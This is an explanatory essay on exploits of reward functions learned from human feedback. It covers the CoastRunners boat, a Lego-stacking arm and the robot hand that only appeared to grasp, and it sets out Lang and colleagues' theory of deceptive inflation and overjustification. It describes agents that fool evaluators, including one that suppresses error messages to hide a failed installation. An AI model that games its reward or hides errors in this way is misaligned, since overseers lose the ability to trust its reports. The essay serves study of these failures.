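# Exploits of reward functions learned from human feedback, and what they showed about learning as a cure for reward gaming

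## Hand-written rewards, learned rewards and what learning was expected to fix

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number scoring what it did. Training adjusts the agent so that the total of these numbers rises over many attempts. The reward function is the rule that sets the numbers, and the policy is the agent's learned rule for picking actions. A reward function for chess is easy to write. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one and 0 for everything else. Driving a car or tidying a kitchen has no such formula, and what people write instead usually captures only part of what they want.

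Agents regularly find ways to collect a hand-written reward without doing the task. As a remedy, researchers proposed having people judge the agent's behaviour, training a neural network to predict their judgements, and using the network's output as the reward. Agents exploited some of those learned rewards too. In the most famous case, a simulated robot hand only appeared to grasp an object. How much such cases count against the remedy depends on how it works and on what its proponents had claimed for it.

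### Two hand-written rewards that went wrong

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark on the assumption that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

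The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. Circling was the better policy under that score because the targets kept reappearing, so the behavior was not a malfunction.

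*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective but not the outcome its designers intended. In reinforcement learning, people also call this reward hacking. The DeepMind group had collected around 60 examples by then. They class the boat as a failure of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal that is too hard to reach by chance. Shaping can change which policy is best, unless the extra reward equals the change in some measure of progress. In that case, an agent that undoes its progress also loses the reward it gained. Targets that give reward again on every lap do not meet this condition.

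The other case is from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), in which Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. An agent rewarded only for a finished stack learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers therefore added rewards for intermediate steps, giving 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for completing the stack. They counted the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, reasoning that only a held brick could be that high.

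That reasoning depends on which point of the brick the program measures. In Popov's version, the grasping reward used the wrong reference point, which sounds like a bug, and the agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. In Krakovna and colleagues' version, the reward was for the height of the red brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is overturned. That sounds like an incomplete description of the goal. In both versions, the agent raised the measured height without stacking anything. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller description that would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick, but it is easy to leave out one of these conditions.

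Popov and colleagues were also surprised by an agent on the same task that held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) attributes these failures to general causes rather than careless designers. The causes include goals that the agent can only partly observe, and measures that track success until an agent optimises them hard. Krakovna and colleagues add that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a worse one would have missed. If they are right, a designer who patches loopholes one at a time will have more to patch as agents improve.

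### Learning a reward from comparisons

Someone who cannot write a formula for a good backflip can still recognise one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, built a training method on that asymmetry. The basic idea was older, as they acknowledge; their contribution was to make it work with large neural networks. Having a person score everything was out of the question, because the agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So they trained a network to stand in for the person. The method runs as a loop:

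1. The agent acts in its environment, at first at random.
2. The software picks two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person, the evaluator. The evaluator chooses the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". An average judgement takes three to five seconds.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give each moment of behaviour a number, such that the clips people preferred get the higher totals.
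4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the reward model's output. The changed behaviour then supplies new clips for step 2.

These steps run in parallel throughout training. The evaluator sees less than 1 percent of what the agent does, and the reward model has to predict the reward for the rest. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and averaged their predictions. They also used disagreement among the models to choose which clips to show the evaluator, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random.

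Step 3 needs a rule connecting rewards to choices. The method uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise preferences into scores. Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the reward model's output when the agent sees observation $o_t$ and takes action $a_t$. The predicted probability that the evaluator prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

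The prediction depends only on the difference between the two sums. If the first clip's total exceeds the second's by $d$, the formula reduces to $1/(1+e^{-d})$. When the totals are equal, the evaluator is predicted to choose each clip half the time. The predicted probability of choosing the first clip rises to 73 percent when the difference is 1 and 88 percent when it is 2. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to give the odds of a win.

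Training then looks for the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable, by minimising

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{D} \big[\, m \log p + (1-m) \log (1-p) \,\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of recorded comparisons, excluding pairs that the evaluator could not compare. For each comparison, $p$ is the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers the first clip, and $m$ encodes the actual answer: 1 for the first clip, 0 for the second and one half for a tie. Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a total reward 1 higher than the second. If the evaluator also prefers the first clip, the comparison adds about 0.31 to the loss. If the evaluator prefers the second, it adds about 1.31, and training narrows the gap between the two totals or reverses their order.

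People also misclick and lose attention, even when one clip is far better than the other. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that an evaluator answers at random 10 percent of the time. Under that assumption, the predicted probability that an evaluator prefers a clip cannot exceed 95 percent, however large the difference in reward, and one careless answer has only a limited effect on the fit. The correction only covers random mistakes. If evaluators consistently prefer a clip for a bad reason, learning that reason lowers the reward model's loss, because nothing in the data distinguishes a shared mistake from a preference.

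The formula also makes a more debatable assumption, that people judge a clip by adding up the reward earned during it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of a task with a reward of −1 per time step. Any two clips of two steps each total −2, so the formula predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one, even if one shows much better decisions. The paper's alternative scores a clip by how far it departs from the best possible decisions, and it predicted real people's choices better. Van Roy makes the related point that people tend to prefer clips that are heading toward a good outcome, and that a reward model fitted by summation can end up rewarding progress toward the outcome as if it were the outcome itself. This is similar to rewarding a boat for hitting targets instead of for finishing the race.

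### The hope and the evidence for it

Clark and Amodei ended their post on the boat with possible remedies. Besides more careful reward design, they listed learning from human demonstrations, learning from human feedback, and inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. They wrote that these approaches "may help to reduce cases of misspecified rewards", and suggested that a very small amount of human feedback "might have prevented this agent from going around in circles".

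That is plausible, but the post reports no experiment testing it, and the result would depend on what the evaluator sees. The post describes judging the quality of whole attempts at the race, whereas the method published six months later used clips of under two seconds. For Atari games, evaluators were told to judge only the events in the clip and not to worry about how the agent had got there. In a clip that short, a boat knocking over a target could easily look better than one crossing open water. An evaluator who knew that the aim was to finish the race would probably still object to the boat catching fire and going the wrong way.

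By June 2017 the language was more ambitious. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) opens with the aim to "remove the need for humans to write goal functions", which it presents as progress towards safe AI because a slightly wrong goal can produce dangerous behaviour. In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) likewise said that the method removes the need to specify a goal in advance. They also stressed that a person who keeps watching can spot and correct undesired behaviour as it appears. Their case therefore depends on judging behaviour being easier than specifying a goal, and on the judging continuing throughout training.

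The showpiece was a backflip. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to flip backwards, land upright and repeat, using about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of an evaluator's time. Over the same period the agent accumulated roughly 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick. They published the result, which multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a bonus factor:

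$$r = \text{backroll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{vel\_act} + 0.05\,\text{backslide})$$

The variable vel_act measures how strongly the motors drive the joints in the direction they are already moving, and backslide is the speed of backward travel. An agent trained on this formula does flip, but OpenAI judged its flip much less elegant than that of the agent trained on comparisons. The formula has no term for landing well, whereas an evaluator would notice how well the agent landed without being told to.

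The backflip is good evidence that human comparisons can convey, with little effort, a goal that is awkward to put into a formula. But it is a single task, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves, knowing exactly what they wanted and judging elegance by their own taste. More importantly for reward gaming, the robot didn't game the hand-written reward; it did flip, though clumsily. The backflip is therefore evidence about the effort of specifying a behaviour, but hardly any evidence about whether a learned reward is harder to exploit.

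Christiano and colleagues also ran a larger set of tests on standard benchmark tasks, hiding each task's own reward from the agent and using it only to measure the outcome. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons came close to matching training on the hidden reward. With one robot, called Ant, human feedback clearly beat artificial feedback computed from the hidden reward, apparently because the instructions asked evaluators to favour a robot standing upright. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, evaluators tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the actual score. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

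The method was cheap enough to be practical. Five thousand judgements took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. These tests show that a reward model can recover an objective somebody has already written down, but because they measured success with a hand-written reward, they could not show that learning avoids the faults of such rewards.

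### Whether anyone promised a cure

The people who proposed learned rewards had already described how they might fail. In June 2016, a year before the backflip, Amodei, Olah and colleagues warned that a learned reward function over many dimensions might be open to hacking if its values were pathologically high along even one of them. They were thinking of adversarial examples, which are inputs that look ordinary or meaningless to a person but make a neural network give a wildly wrong answer. They also considered training a reward function in advance and then fixing it so that the agent could not influence it, but noted that this would prevent further learning of the reward function and could open other vulnerabilities.

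The boat post repeated the warning in December, saying a network that extrapolates rewards to a new setting could produce "unnatural" regions of high reward that correspond to no reasonable goal. The passage concerns rewards inferred from other games, not rewards fitted to human feedback, but the mechanism is the same. The network has to extrapolate to situations outside its training data, and the policy moves towards those whose reward the network overestimates.

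The June 2017 announcements from OpenAI and DeepMind included failures of learned rewards. OpenAI published a video of the robot hand that had fooled its evaluators and wrote that the algorithm is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. DeepMind published a video of a Pong agent that rallied endlessly after human feedback stopped, and called this reward hacking. Because both labs published these failures, it is hard to accuse them of promising that learning would cure reward gaming.

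Christiano and colleagues come closest to a promise in the paper's introduction, where they write that collecting feedback throughout training "prevents [the system being trained] from exploiting weaknesses of the learned reward function". The supporting experiments compare continuous feedback with feedback gathered only at the start. They support the claim that continuous feedback stopped particular exploits in particular games, but not a general guarantee. If the sentence is read as a general guarantee, the robot hand in OpenAI's post is a direct counterexample.

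A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which set out a research programme built on learned rewards, hedged more explicitly. It says that improving the reward model can in principle solve reward gaming, but describes whether this works in practice as one of the biggest open questions and "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

The simpler story soon emerged, mostly from other sources. In July, Engadget (2017) wrote that the two companies had turned to human input to tackle the problem of machines that cheat their reward systems, and imagined such collaborations keeping machines from destroying humanity. Its main reservation was that human feedback takes too much time. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) had been more careful in June, writing that the method could help prevent such problems and quoting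 OpenAI on the method's dependence on the evaluator. In November, the abstract for a Cambridge seminar, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Yung, 2017), repeated the line about removing the need to write goal functions and speculated that the approach might extend to learning moral values. It did not mention the hand or the Pong rallies.

Academic summaries can compress the history in a similar way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) says that learning the objective from feedback "circumvents reward engineering challenges", and cites the boat among the failures that motivate the approach. Its next paragraphs say that how well this works is debated, and mention agents that exploit errors in human judgement, but a reader who stops at the motivation would think that human feedback has dealt with the problem the boat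 illustrates.

In the speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) returned to the boat and asked whether it differs at all from a language model trained on some confusing reward that correlates with being helpful. He answered that it does not. This was a remark to a conference audience, not a research finding, but Clark was one of the two people who had suggested in 2016 that a little feedback might have been enough.

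## The robot hand that only appeared to grasp

The best-known exploit of a learned reward is documented in one paragraph and one animation. In its post of 13 June 2017 announcing the method, OpenAI warned that agents in some domains can adopt policies that trick the evaluators, and gave one example. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp items instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that on video it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help evaluators judge depth, and wrote that this had addressed "this particular problem".

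OpenAI did not report a success rate or the number of runs. It also did not say how many comparisons the evaluators made, whether they were contractors or the researchers, or how often the hand actually grasped the object once the lines were in place.

### A thin record

Later writers usually cite a different document. When Krakovna and colleagues included the animation in their 2020 post, they credited it to the paper by Christiano and colleagues. That paper covers only the benchmark tasks, the backflip, a robot called Half-Cheetah moving forward on one leg, and a car in Enduro that keeps level with the traffic. None of these involves grasping, so a reader who looks there for a success rate will not find the experiment.

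The animation shows the hand hovering near a yellow ball on a platform, with a red ball floating above, perhaps to mark where the yellow one should go. OpenAI presented it as a recording of the trick, but also pointed out the white lines in it, which were added to fix the problem. So it is probably not the video that misled the evaluators. The researchers may have replayed the old behaviour with the lines drawn in, but they did not say whether they had.

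Retellings have added detail to OpenAI's account. Lang and Forré (2025) write in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that the evaluators "sometimes believed" the hand was grasping the ball, which suggests that at other times they were not fooled. OpenAI gave no indication of whether that was so.

The paragraph is still enough to establish that the exploit happened. People judged videos, and an agent trained on their judgements learned a behaviour that only looked right. This one case is a counterexample, but it provides no evidence about frequency. OpenAI's account is compatible with hovering in one run in fifty, which would make it an oddity caused by the camera placement, or in every run, which would mean that evaluators with that view could not have taught grasping at all.

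### From a camera view to a policy

A flat picture shows where things lie across the frame but not how far away they are. Everything along a straight line from the camera appears at the same spot in the picture, so a hand halfway between the camera and a ball overlaps the ball much as a hand around the ball would. Size and shadow give some clue to distance, but a nearer hand only looks somewhat bigger, and an evaluator who spends a few seconds on two short clips could easily miss that.

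OpenAI did not publish the hand's training history, but if it used the training loop described in the paper, training probably went roughly as follows. At first the hand moves at random. Evaluators compare a clip in which it is far from the ball with one in which it overlaps the ball, and they choose the overlap because it looks like a step towards a grasp. The reward model fits those choices, and the reinforcement learning algorithm makes the overlapping movements more frequent. New clips then show more overlap, some of it steady enough to pass for a grasp, and the evaluators prefer those clips too. They would also approve of a real grasp, but the fingers would have to close around the ball without knocking it away, which random movements seldom achieve. Hovering is easier to discover because the hand only has to be somewhere on the line between the camera and the ball.

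This sequence could occur even if the reward model learned the evaluators' judgements correctly. In Christiano and colleagues' robotics experiments, evaluators watched video, while the reward model received the agent's own observations, which are numbers such as positions and velocities. If OpenAI set up the hand in the same way, the reward model may well have had the information to tell a hover from a grasp. But the evaluators mistakenly approved of both, so the reward model learned to reward both.

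For the same reason, the method's safeguards would have helped little. The allowance for random answers doesn't help with a camera angle that misleads every evaluator in the same way. Comparing several reward models reveals where their predictions differ, but models trained on the judgments of the same misled evaluators would tend to give hovering similar scores. Continuous feedback, the safeguard Christiano and colleagues stressed most, makes the problem worse here, because the evaluators watched the hand hover and approved of it again.

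Christiano and colleagues had met a milder form of the underlying problem. The standard versions of their robotics tasks penalise large torques, which are strong turning forces at the joints. People watching a video cannot see torque directly, so the researchers removed the penalty. This was sensible for a benchmark meant to compare what an agent learned from people with what it learned from a formula. Grasping allows no such adjustment, because the hand's distance from the ball is an essential part of the task.

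Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator". This is a fair description of the outcome, but the agent need not have had any intention or any representation of a person watching. Training made rewarded movements more likely, and those were the movements that looked like grasping from one particular angle. The camera's position shaped the policy through the evaluators' choices, even if the policy never received that position as an input.

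Moving the camera after training, with no further learning, would test how much the policy depended on the viewer. If the policy had only learned a rewarded position, the hand would keep hovering in the old place, and the new view would show that it wasn't grasping the object. If the hand moved to block the new line of sight, that would suggest the agent was tracking the viewer. OpenAI reported no such test, and the simpler explanation, that the policy learned a position, accounts for everything in its paragraph on the hand.

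### Why the white lines were only a local repair

The lines changed what the evaluators could see, and therefore how they answered, but left the learning algorithm the same. Once evaluators can tell a hand in front of the ball from a hand around it, they can prefer the grasp, the reward model can learn the difference, and the robot is no longer rewarded for hovering.

But the white lines supplied only one missing piece of information, depth, for one task. A video with perfect depth cues still doesn't show how firmly the fingers grip, or whether the ball would slip out if the arm moved faster. An agent could exploit either gap if evaluators consistently misjudged it. The repair also depended on somebody noticing the problem. This was manageable in a simulation, because researchers could view the scene from the side or read off the exact positions of the hand and ball, and they knew what counted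 as a grasp. When evaluators judge work that nobody can easily inspect from another angle, they may never learn that they need similar cues.

*RLHS* (2025) applies a similar repair to chatbots that advise customers on what to buy, where the missing information is about the future. A customer who rates the conversation on the spot can only guess how the purchase will turn out, so a chatbot can earn a good rating by making the customer too optimistic. The paper proposes simulating the customer's decision and its result, and collecting the rating only after the evaluator has seen that result. Like the depth cue, the simulated result helps the evaluator only with the facts it reveals. If the simulation left out a defect that appears after a year, the rating would not reflect it.

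### What the evaluator believes

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this kind of failure mathematically. They mention the hand only in passing, and their examples involve software, but the model fits the hand well.

The full course of events in an episode, $\vec s$, has a true return $G(\vec s)$, which is the total of the true reward. The evaluator sees only a sequence of observations $\vec o$, such as a video, and forms a belief $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$, which assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced it. To compare two videos, the evaluator works out the expected return of each under that belief. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability of choosing each video, using these expected returns instead of the true ones.

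The standard method takes no account of that difference. It treats a preference as a verdict on what the agent did, when it is really a verdict on what the evaluator thinks the agent did. Suppose that the same events always produce the same video, and write $\vec O(\vec s)$ for the video that $\vec s$ produces. Lang and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons the method then recovers, up to an added constant, the observed return

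$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s'} B\big(\vec s' \mid \vec O(\vec s)\big)\, G(\vec s')$$

The observed return of a video is the average true return of everything the evaluator thinks might have happened, weighted by the evaluator's probabilities. A policy $\pi$ has an average true return $J(\pi)$ and an average observed return $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$. Training should find the policy with the highest $J$, but the best policy under the learned reward is the one with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, meaning the one whose behaviour looks best to the evaluator.

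To illustrate the gap with invented numbers, suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. On plain video, a grasp and a hover look the same, and the evaluator gives each a 0.8 probability of being a grasp. The agent can either try to grasp, which succeeds one time in five and otherwise fails visibly, or hover, which it can do every time.

Trying to grasp has a true value of 0.2, but the evaluator gives each success only 0.8, so it earns 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Hovering has a true value of 0 and earns 0.8. If depth cues lead the evaluator to assign a 0.95 probability of grasping to a real grasp and 0.05 to a hover, trying to grasp earns 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 and hovering earns 0.05.

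| Policy (invented example) | True value | Earned on plain video | Earned with depth cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to grasp | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Hover | 0 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

More sceptical evaluators would lower the 0.8, but they wouldn't make grasping earn more reward than hovering as long as the two behaviours look the same. If the evaluator believes both to be grasps with probability $p$, trying to grasp earns $0.2p$ and hovering earns $p$, so hovering earns five times as much for any $p$ above zero. If $p$ is zero, neither earns anything, and the agent has no reason to prefer grasping. Even an agent that never missed would earn only $p$, the same as one that hovered.

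Lang and colleagues give a small abstract example of the same difficulty. The best of three actions occasionally goes wrong, and a worse action that never goes wrong produces an identical observation. The learned reward has to give the two look-alikes the same value no matter how the evaluator answers comparisons, so training has no reason to pick the best action.

Depth cues make trying to grasp the better policy only if the evaluator mistakes a hover for a grasp less than 19 percent of the time, given the other numbers. That threshold depends on the agent's skill. If the agent succeeded one time in a hundred instead of one in five, trying would earn 0.0095, well below the 0.05 from hovering. Hovering could therefore still be the better policy early in training, even though it fools the evaluator only one time in twenty.

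### Two ways of looking better than one is

Lang and colleagues go on to classify what happens when the best-looking policy is not the best policy. For any course of events they define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

$$E^+(\vec s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) - G(\vec s)\big), \qquad E^-(\vec s) = \max\big(0,\; G(\vec s) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)\big)$$

Averaging the overestimation and underestimation errors over everything a policy does gives $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$, respectively. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks better. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower but it is actually worse, which means the agent has given up something of value to make a good impression.

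They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the advisor better informed but waste most of the meeting.

Their software examples show how opposite attitudes in the evaluator lead to the two failures. In one, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The evaluator reads only a log, and the agent can add a command that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent never tried to install it, or the installation failed and the agent hid the error. An evaluator who rarely suspects hiding will prefer this log to one that shows an error, so training favours hiding errors.

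In the other example, the agent installs a Python library whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The agent can switch on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but fills the log with text the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator is too suspicious of silence, training favours the long log. The researchers trained agents on the choices of simulated evaluators who varied in suspicion. In the first example, the agent changed its behaviour exactly where the theory predicted. In the second, the results differed from the prediction in four settings.

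Their main theorem is that if a policy is best under $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not under $J$, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best under $J$ but not under $J_{\text{obs}}$.

The proof is short. For every course of events, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the observed return minus the true return, since at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over a policy's behaviour gives

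$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The best-looking policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so the right-hand side is larger for the best-looking policy. The left-hand side must therefore be larger too, which requires at least one of the two failures, more overestimation or less underestimation.

The same calculation works for the invented numbers. With plain video, trying to grasp has no overestimation error and an underestimation error of 0.04, because the evaluator undervalues one attempt in five by 0.2. Hovering has an overestimation error of 0.8 and no underestimation error. Switching from trying to hovering raises apparent value by 0.64 and lowers true value by 0.2, so the gap between them grows by 0.84. This equals the 0.8 rise in overestimation error plus the 0.04 fall in underestimation error.

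By these definitions, hovering is both deceptive inflation and overjustification. The second label is slightly odd, because hovering gives the evaluator no useful information. The underestimation error disappears simply because the hand no longer makes any real grasps to undervalue. So overjustification doesn't always mean behaviour like the student's, and deceptive inflation is the more informative label for the hand.

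Lang and colleagues take the word "deceptive" from a definition of deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Their mathematics does not refer to what the agent intends or represents, so the hand would qualify as deceptive in their sense even if its policy were a simple table of positions and movements. They distinguish their subject from work that makes intention part of deception, and from the hypothetical case of an AI system that pretends to share people's goals while planning to take over.

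### How much the theorem establishes

The theorem describes how training fails, but doesn't show that it will fail or how often. It doesn't apply when the policy that looks best is also the best one, which can happen even if evaluators make large mistakes. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the evaluator overrates a policy that is still the best available, and others in which a policy is better than it looks but still a poor choice. Evidence that an agent looks better than it is therefore doesn't by itself prove that training picked the wrong policy.

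The model also assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that maximises the learned reward perfectly. These assumptions rule out the reward model's errors on unfamiliar behaviour and the side effects of imperfect training, leaving the evaluator's limited view as the only source of trouble. This strengthens the analysis, because the hand would still hover, so more data or a larger reward model would not help. The model also requires the same events to always produce the same video, which is harmless for a fixed camera in a simulator but less so for a real camera with a noisy picture.

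Its assumption about people is less realistic, since nobody watching a two-second clip assigns probabilities to every possible sequence of events and averages the returns. The researchers admit this and call their assumption optimistic, because they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. That seems right for the hand, since evaluators who go by a general impression are unlikely to judge depth better than the model's careful reasoners.

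In the model, the evaluator's belief depends only on the video, not on which policy produced it. Lang and colleagues prove that the gap between $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ vanishes if the evaluator knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it. For example, an evaluator who knew that the hand always hovers would give every apparent grasp a value of zero. The researchers call this case unrealistic. Partial knowledge helps much less, because an evaluator who has only heard about the trick will mark down everything that looks like a grasp, including real grasps.

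A further simplification is that the observations depend only on the state of the environment, so the agent has no other way to influence the evaluator, such as telling a client that investments are doing well. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) more directly studies actions that affect what people can find out. An assistant and a person each see only part of a situation, and interference is an action that leaves the person with less information about the state than another available action would. A hand that blocks the camera's view of the ball resembles this, since a grasp and a hover could produce the same picture, while a hand held to one side would leave the ball visible.

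A learned reward can favor hiding something bad even when the agent did not cause it. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an episode sometimes starts in a bad state by chance. The agent could pass through a valuable state next, but the resulting video would reveal the bad start. Under the learned reward, the agent may skip the valuable state because the shorter route leaves the evaluator unsure how the episode began.

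### Correcting for a limited view

A natural reply is that designers who know what the evaluator can and cannot see need not take the judgements at face value. Lang and Forré apply this idea to the robot hand. Suppose the evaluator approves when the hand only hovers, and the designers know that the evaluator believed the ball was in the hand. Then the approval is evidence that people want grasping, and the designers can credit it to grasping rather than to hovering.

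The invented example shows when this works. Let $g$ be the unknown value of a grasp and $h$ the unknown value of a hover, measured from a visible failure at 0, and suppose that an evaluator who doubts a grasp takes it for a hover. On plain video both behaviours produce the same picture, so the evaluator's choices reveal only one quantity:

$$0.8\,g + 0.2\,h = 0.8$$

The true values, $g=1$ and $h=0$, fit this equation. So do $g=0$ and $h=4$, which would mean that people value hovering and don't care about grasping. Even with perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs and unlimited comparisons, a learner couldn't tell the two solutions apart.

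Now add a weak depth cue. The evaluator believes a real grasp to be a grasp with probability 0.6 and a hover to be one with probability 0.4. Ordinary training still goes wrong, since trying to grasp earns 0.12 and hovering earns 0.4. But there are now two distinguishable pictures and so two equations:

$$0.6\,g + 0.4\,h = 0.6, \qquad 0.4\,g + 0.6\,h = 0.4$$

The only solution is $g=1$ and $h=0$. A learner given these probabilities recovers the true objective from an evaluator who is wrong 40 percent of the time.

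Lang and colleagues prove the general version. Even if the evaluator's beliefs are known exactly, the feedback fits every return function of the form

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is any change to the true return that averages out to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible observation. (The change must also be one that some reward function could produce.) They call the set of such changes the ambiguity. With plain video, lowering $g$ by 1 and raising $h$ by 4 is one of them, since $-0.8 + 0.8 = 0$. With the weak cue, no change except zero passes the test for both pictures.

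The paper's software examples differ in whether the feedback determines the objective. In the library example it does, because the ambiguity vanishes. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages, so the feedback fixes only an average of the values of succeeding with and without suppression. That average is compatible with an objective that gives enormous reward to succeeding with errors suppressed. An agent that learned that objective would hide its errors, even though the learner had modelled the evaluator correctly.

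The researchers tried the correction on four settings of these examples, using simulated evaluators whose beliefs they had chosen. Ordinary training picked the wrong action in all four. Training that took the beliefs into account picked the best action in three and still hid errors in the fourth, where ambiguity remained. Two of the three successes were expected from the theory. In the other, the theory had also predicted ambiguity, and the researchers put the success down to luck. The experiment therefore confirms that the correction can work in tiny environments where the evaluators' beliefs are known.

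In practice no one knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred objective. How small they must be depends on how different the pictures look. If the designers assume beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3 for the weak cue when the truth is 0.6 and 0.4, solving the equations gives $g=0.75$ and $h=0.25$. Trying to grasp is then worth 0.15 and hovering 0.25, so the agent hovers, and an error of 0.1 in the assumed beliefs has undone the correction.

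### From beliefs about events to beliefs about features

Lang and colleagues point out that specifying a probability for every possible course of events is hopeless outside toy examples. They suggested instead modelling people's beliefs about the features those people care about, and Lang and Forré developed the idea the following year. In their version, the evaluator assigns a value to each feature on a list, such as "the ball is in the hand". A behaviour has each feature to some degree, and the evaluator has a belief about that degree, which may be wrong. The feedback is the sum, over all the features, of the believed degree times the value.

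The same problem can arise without a bad camera angle. An evaluator may see everything and still misjudge it, like someone who reads a complete mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct. Visual cues such as white lines can't help in that case, because the evaluator lacks the skill to judge what they see.

Lang and Forré show that the feedback determines the objective if the features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believed were present in the examples. They illustrate this with an evaluator who judges four blocks of code for security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block contains a security hole, which the evaluator misses. Since the evaluator never believes a hole is present, the feedback contains no information about how bad holes are and is compatible with an objective that rewards them.

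Adding a fifth block with a hole that the evaluator does notice removes the ambiguity. The evaluator still misjudges the earlier block, but a learner that accounts for that mistake can now infer the right objective. For the hand, this suggests that designers could keep the misleading camera for most clips as long as evaluators could tell in some clips that the hand was only hovering, perhaps from a side view. The designers would still have to know which clips had misled people, in which case they could often just correct the judgements.

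Lang and Forré address part of this problem. Designers can use a richer set of features than the evaluator's, as long as a linear formula can recover both the evaluator's features and beliefs from it, so they don't need the evaluator's exact list. Lang and Forré propose looking for such a set inside large neural networks trained on broad data, partly because other researchers have found ways to map those networks' internal activity onto concepts that people understand. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiment with human evaluators, so it is still an open question whether a network can represent people's mistaken beliefs well enough for this purpose.

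Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object to the strategy of writing down what an evaluator believes. They argue that beliefs specified by hand for one environment don't carry over to language-model agents that search the web or shop online, where there is no fixed list of things an evaluator could be mistaken about. They keep the earlier diagnosis and restate it as an inequality: a worse policy can look best only if the evaluation errs in its favour by at least as much as the policy falls short of the best one in true value.

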